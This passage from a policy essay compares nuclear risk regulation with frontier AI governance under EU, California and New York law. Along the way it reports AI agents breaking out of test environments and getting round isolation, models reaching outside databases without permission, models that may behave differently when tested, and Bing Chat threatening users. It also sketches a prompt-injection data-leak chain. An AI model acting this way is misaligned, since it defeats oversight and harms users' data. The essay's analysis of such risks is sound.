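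In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj urged AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation, arguing that they too are hostages of one another. A disaster at one developer could indeed bring harsh rules for all. But AI developers compete fiercely, and Anthropic redacts reviews partly to keep information from its rivals. Peer inspectors could start with practices that reveal little to competitors, such as how a company seals its test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step towards peer inspection in 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's models. The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer inspectors would also need the backing of a regulator with the power to order shutdowns.

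### Fukushima and the hazard left out

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant. Its owner, TEPCO, had planned for 5.7 metres. The water flooded generators and electrical equipment, much of it in basements. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted over the following days.

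A large tsunami struck the region around the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 869, and in 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for more research and did not raise its defences in the meantime.

Leaving such a flood out of the event tree can make the estimated risk far too low. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a wave disables both generators and prevents anyone from restoring power in time. That alone gives a yearly risk of core damage of 0.001, which is 500 times the 0.000002 in the table. Better data on generators would not correct the estimate, because the flood would still be missing even if every number in the table were exactly right.

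Two older kinds of protection did help. The Onagawa plant, nearer the earthquake's centre, survived a wave of similar height because its builders had put it on higher ground. At Fukushima Daiichi itself, the one generator that kept running was air-cooled and stood above the flood, and it saved two reactors. The NRC drew a similar conclusion and ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places for use in an emergency, whatever its cause.

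### Attempts to adapt the methods to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to turn these methods into a procedure for AI. Assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each item at the highest level the system could plausibly reach and ask what harm would become possible. They consider both harm from dangerous things the system does well and harm from its mistakes.

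Next, they trace the steps from the system to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. In one of their examples, a form of prompt injection, an attacker plants a document among those an AI assistant draws on, the assistant takes it in, and a later question causes it to send private data to the attacker. If the chances of these steps in a year were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each given the steps before it, the chance of the leak would be 3%.

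The assessors report that figure approximately, by choosing one of nine broad bands of likelihood, mostly separated by powers of ten, and one of six levels of severity, up to global catastrophe. They write down their evidence and assumptions. If they still disagree after comparing reasons, the highest well-supported estimate stands. The final report card shows the highest risk found in each area, so that averaging cannot hide a serious danger. However, the highest risk does not show when many small dangers add up to a large one. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, but readers would have to add up the risks themselves.

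When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, it was an early version of a spreadsheet in its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked how it splits up complicated scenarios and records uncertainty, and they asked for exercises to train assessors' judgement. This feedback shows that people find the method usable, but it doesn't test whether the estimates are accurate. Other models of catastrophic AI risk also lack evidence that their estimates are accurate.

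Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models of the same risk with different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of the expected damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them. The NRC allowed much the same use of the Reactor Safety Study in 1979, and Murray and colleagues recommend it for their cybercrime models.

### Where the comparison fails

Engineers know a reactor's physics and components, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can break a modern AI model into components with known failure rates. They compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

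Reactors also change so little that a test result can still apply ten years later. If 100 plants each test two generators every month, they record 2,400 starts a year, enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. An AI developer can run more tests than that in an afternoon, but the next model may behave differently. Even the present model may behave differently outside the test, whereas a valve works the same whether or not an inspector is watching.

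Nuclear regulators do face one kind of danger that adapts, sabotage, and they do not rely on a probability to guard against it. The NRC describes the attackers a plant must defeat, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from an insider. About every three years, a trained team stages a mock attack. This approach is a better model for AI misuse and misalignment than the event tree. METR's exercise, in which a researcher acted as a misaligned model inside Anthropic, was an early version of such a test, but no regulator has described the attackers that AI safeguards must withstand.

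Nuclear regulators also had time to learn from accidents. Countries built their nuclear institutions over decades, often after disasters. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance cannot count on this, because the harm may be more severe and the time to respond shorter. Countries also share a scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials abroad can quickly grasp how serious one is. AI incidents are harder to classify, since one incident may involve hacking, privacy and biological safety. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies and governments file plans in advance for responding to particular emergencies, so that a public body can find gaps between the plans.

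### Which methods carry over

Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want the same for AI, but acknowledge that developers cannot yet give such guarantees about a model's behaviour, and call for research into AI that people can prove safe. In the meantime, developers can get firmer guarantees from the systems around the model. For example, a computer with no physical connection to the internet contains a model whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

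Defence in depth therefore transfers to AI better than the probability calculations do, as long as the layers are different. Before the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic had trusted their test environments so much that they did without other safeguards. One mistaken assumption had removed several layers, much as one fire did at Browns Ferry. A developer can look for such assumptions without knowing any failure rates, by listing, for each belief it relies on, every safeguard that would be lost if that belief were false.

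Probabilities are still useful for the parts that behave like machinery. A developer can measure how often an alarm reaches the person on duty, or how often a network block fails, and those figures will still hold for the next model if the equipment stays the same. It can then use an event tree to decide which parts to improve first. It should not multiply these figures by a guess about the model's intentions and publish the result as the chance of a catastrophe, which would repeat the mistake of the 1975 executive summary.

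## Should rules wait for better evidence?

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors before anyone could estimate their risk, while Congress tightened drug law only after sulfanilamide elixir had killed people. Legislators now face the same choice over AI. If they act early, they may write the wrong measure into law. Suppose that in 2023 a country had banned any model that passed a set of quick tests on biological weapons. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most such tests, and the company still could not tell whether the danger was high. The country would have had to ban the leading models or rewrite the law. If legislators wait until the measures are good, they may act only after people have been harmed.

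### The case for evidence first

Most people who call for evidence-based AI policy accept that some rules are necessary, but they worry about getting them wrong. They argue that a strict rule needs a strong justification because it is expensive and hard to repeal. In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy".

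They add that the evidence differs greatly between harms. Criminals already use AI for scams and fake sexual images. The evidence that AI could cause a biological attack or escape human control is only partial, and experts make very different predictions.

On this view, rules should be based on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a criminal can find instructions for a biological attack in a library, restricting a model that gives the same instructions prevents little. Checking who orders the biological materials might prevent more, including attacks that involve no AI.

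Supporters conclude that policymakers should match each rule to the evidence for it, and use policy to collect evidence where it is missing. Governments could encourage tests before release, require companies to publish their safety practices, and record harms afterwards. They could also protect independent researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. Governments could agree in advance which findings would trigger which rules, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a response.

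The argument for waiting is convincing when the rules are costly and the harms are moderate. It is weaker for catastrophes, because a larger possible loss justifies precaution at a lower probability, so a legislator who demands strong proof whatever the stakes will act too late.

### How a demand for evidence can cause delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that an industry can use the demand for evidence to postpone rules indefinitely. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, although the government's chief medical officer had reported a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a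 formula for inaction and delay".

Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence about AI is biased, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining its cause. Researchers also focus more on harms that are easy to measure. And a good record can hide a rare danger. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

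Financial interests may add to the bias. Five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had industry positions that it did not list, including one as Meta's vice-president for AI research. A note added later acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not identify them. Readers should have been told about these positions, though a conflict of interest does not refute an argument and is only a reason to check it carefully.

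The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be dishonest, but not that most such demands about AI are. The link between smoking and cancer was well established by 1965, whereas independent experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. A better way to tell honest doubt from stalling is to ask people which result, by which date, would persuade them to support a rule. Asking whether they support more research will not reveal the difference, because tobacco companies paid for research for decades.

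### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

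A reporting rule can be worth its cost even when a strict rule is not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislature thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A strict rule would cost £1.5 billion a year and, if the danger is real, prevent £5 billion of harm a year. Its expected benefit is £1 billion a year, which is less than its cost. A reporting rule would cost £50 million and, if the danger is real, have a 50% chance of revealing it within a year. So there is a 10% chance that the legislature discovers the danger and passes the strict rule, for a net gain of £3.5 billion in the following year. That chance is worth £350 million on average, seven times the cost of the reporting rule. The calculation assumes that legislators act on what they learn, and that the first disaster is not so large that learning from it comes too late.

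Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could require developers to register advanced models, assess their risks, get an independent assessment, document how they would shut a model down, and report serious incidents. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the goals and the United States one, which was to have a government institute for AI safety. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare developers' safety documents in this way.

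### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to explain how developers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused because it thought the Code went far beyond the Act, as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. Meta still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

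A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits to writing a safety framework. METR has published a template that covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, with sections on safety margins and on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

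The Code addresses the lack of a measure by making each developer choose its own. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must define measurable levels in advance and may release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Setting these levels in advance makes it harder for a developer to relax a limit just before a launch, but the developer can still choose a lax limit at the start.

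Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to challenge that choice by demanding documents, obtaining models for testing, ordering corrections and imposing fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It had already spent a year discussing compliance with developers. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue". An association of small technology companies complained of Europe's "silence" about a break-in by AI agents days earlier.

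### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. He wanted rules based on evidence and appointed a group of experts to advise him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the group's principle of "trust but verify". Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, that September.

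AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, applies its main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved, though they do not have to involve any. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risk from models they use internally.

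The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A developer must address any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe, but the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. Nobody has to approve the developer's framework. Under this law, the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own rules, but not for having weak ones. A developer may also weaken its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

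The duty to report incidents also covers only deaths and injuries from certain failures, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 fall outside it, because nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the models had not tried to conceal what they did. It is less clear whether the duty covers the case of OpenAI's agents, since they got round the isolation that the company had imposed.

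### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", an outcome standard with no numerical threshold. The governor negotiated an amendment that removed the ban and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties by 90%. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that requirements for outside audits and protection for whistleblowers were also dropped before the law was finalised.

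What remains of the RAISE Act is close to SB 53, with some useful additions. The amended text (New York State Assembly, 2026) requires a framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail". Developers must register with a new state office and pay its running costs, and the office can require them to report or publish more. The attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

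| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside check before release | Normally required under the Code | Not required | Not required |
| Who judges whether the safeguards are adequate | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer | The developer, though a state office can demand more information |
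| Numerical limit on risk | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a violation in California.

### California's first year and the bills that followed

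*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and 12 colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It presents the law as a response to the dilemma over timing, since the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. It notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The report calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research.

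This field is small. After finishing their work on the report, one of its writers joined Anthropic, an adviser joined OpenAI, and another writer joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

California has begun to fill some of the gaps. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates government-approved auditors and another that requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In September, Newsom asked state agencies to consider mandatory checks. On 7 December, legislators introduced two more bills, AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both in *RTFB*. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research and development and set a minimum for spending on safety. SB 27 shows that a substantive rule does not have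 to rely on measuring risk, since inspectors can measure computing power and spending instead, though someone would still have to decide where to set the limits.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. None would override stronger state laws.

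### Paper compliance

All these laws rely mainly on process duties, and a company can carry out a process without making anything safer, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whistleblower protection to employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on general employment law.

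Casper and colleagues reply that written records change behaviour if outsiders can examine them. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents may lose them a court case. A company with a duty to keep records cannot follow that advice, and once it has recorded a danger, it has a strong reason to deal with it. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

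This reply works only if somebody examines the records, which need not be expensive. If 10% of the factual claims in a company's report are false, an inspector who checks 20 claims at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one false one. California could give a state evaluator the right to make these checks without deciding how to measure safety.

### Weak tests written into law

A legal standard can stay in force after the science behind it is out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. None of the three laws names a test that a model must pass, so developers can replace a saturated benchmark without waiting for legislators to amend the law.

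The laws do lock in one weak measure by using a fixed amount of computing power to determine which models they cover. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2028, below both the American and the European thresholds. Casper and colleagues argue that a poor threshold does little harm in a process rule, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is true if the threshold covers too many models, but if it misses a dangerous one, the government doesn't get the information it wanted.

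California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, because the final bill dropped the attorney general's proposed power to change the definitions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Restoring some version of that power would reduce the risk of locking in an outdated threshold.

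### The penalty for candour

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its commitments but not for making few or vague ones. A developer that makes 40 precise commitments and breaks two risks $2 million in fines, while a rival with four vague ones may risk nothing. For companies of this size, the fines matter less than the headlines and lawsuits that follow an admission. Anthropic's disclosures about its unfiltered contractor platforms and its break-ins brought it this kind of attention. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* adds that detailed reports may expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

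The usual reply is that a legal duty to disclose protects candid companies, because their rivals must disclose too. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* makes this point about SB 53, which requires all the leading companies to do much of what they already claimed to do. Companies may also redact secrets, and the state keeps incident reports confidential. But the duty protects candid companies only if their rivals must disclose in equal detail. New York's "in detail" requirement helps, and its new office could go further by publishing a standard form for every developer. Letting courts compare developers' documents would also help, since a vague framework would then become a liability.

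### Outcomes that regulators could already require

A developer can fulfil its process duties by writing a frank report and following its framework exactly, and still release a model that is too dangerous. An outcome standard would prevent this by limiting the risk, for instance by requiring the yearly chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in 10,000. Today nobody could show that a frontier model met that limit, so a regulator would have to ban every frontier model or accept a number that the developer had largely guessed.

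Regulators can set outcome standards for the measurable parts of the system. They could require that monitors cover all high-risk internal activity, or that an alarm reach someone within ten minutes who has the power to stop a test. Inspectors could check both with an unannounced drill. Such standards would have applied directly to the failures of 2026, when monitors were not running and a warning did not reach the people in charge.

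Liability is another outcome standard, because a court can rule on harm that has already happened without forecasting the risk. It gives a developer a reason to use what it knows, including what no regulator has asked about. It works poorly for the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, and its owners lose no more in a catastrophe than in an ordinary bankruptcy. For those cases a regulator needs the power to stop a model's release on reasonable suspicion, judged case by case. The AI Office can already order a developer to reduce a risk, and the three bills before Congress would let an American regulator block a model. California and New York, where the law depends most on what developers choose to promise, have not given any official the power to block one.
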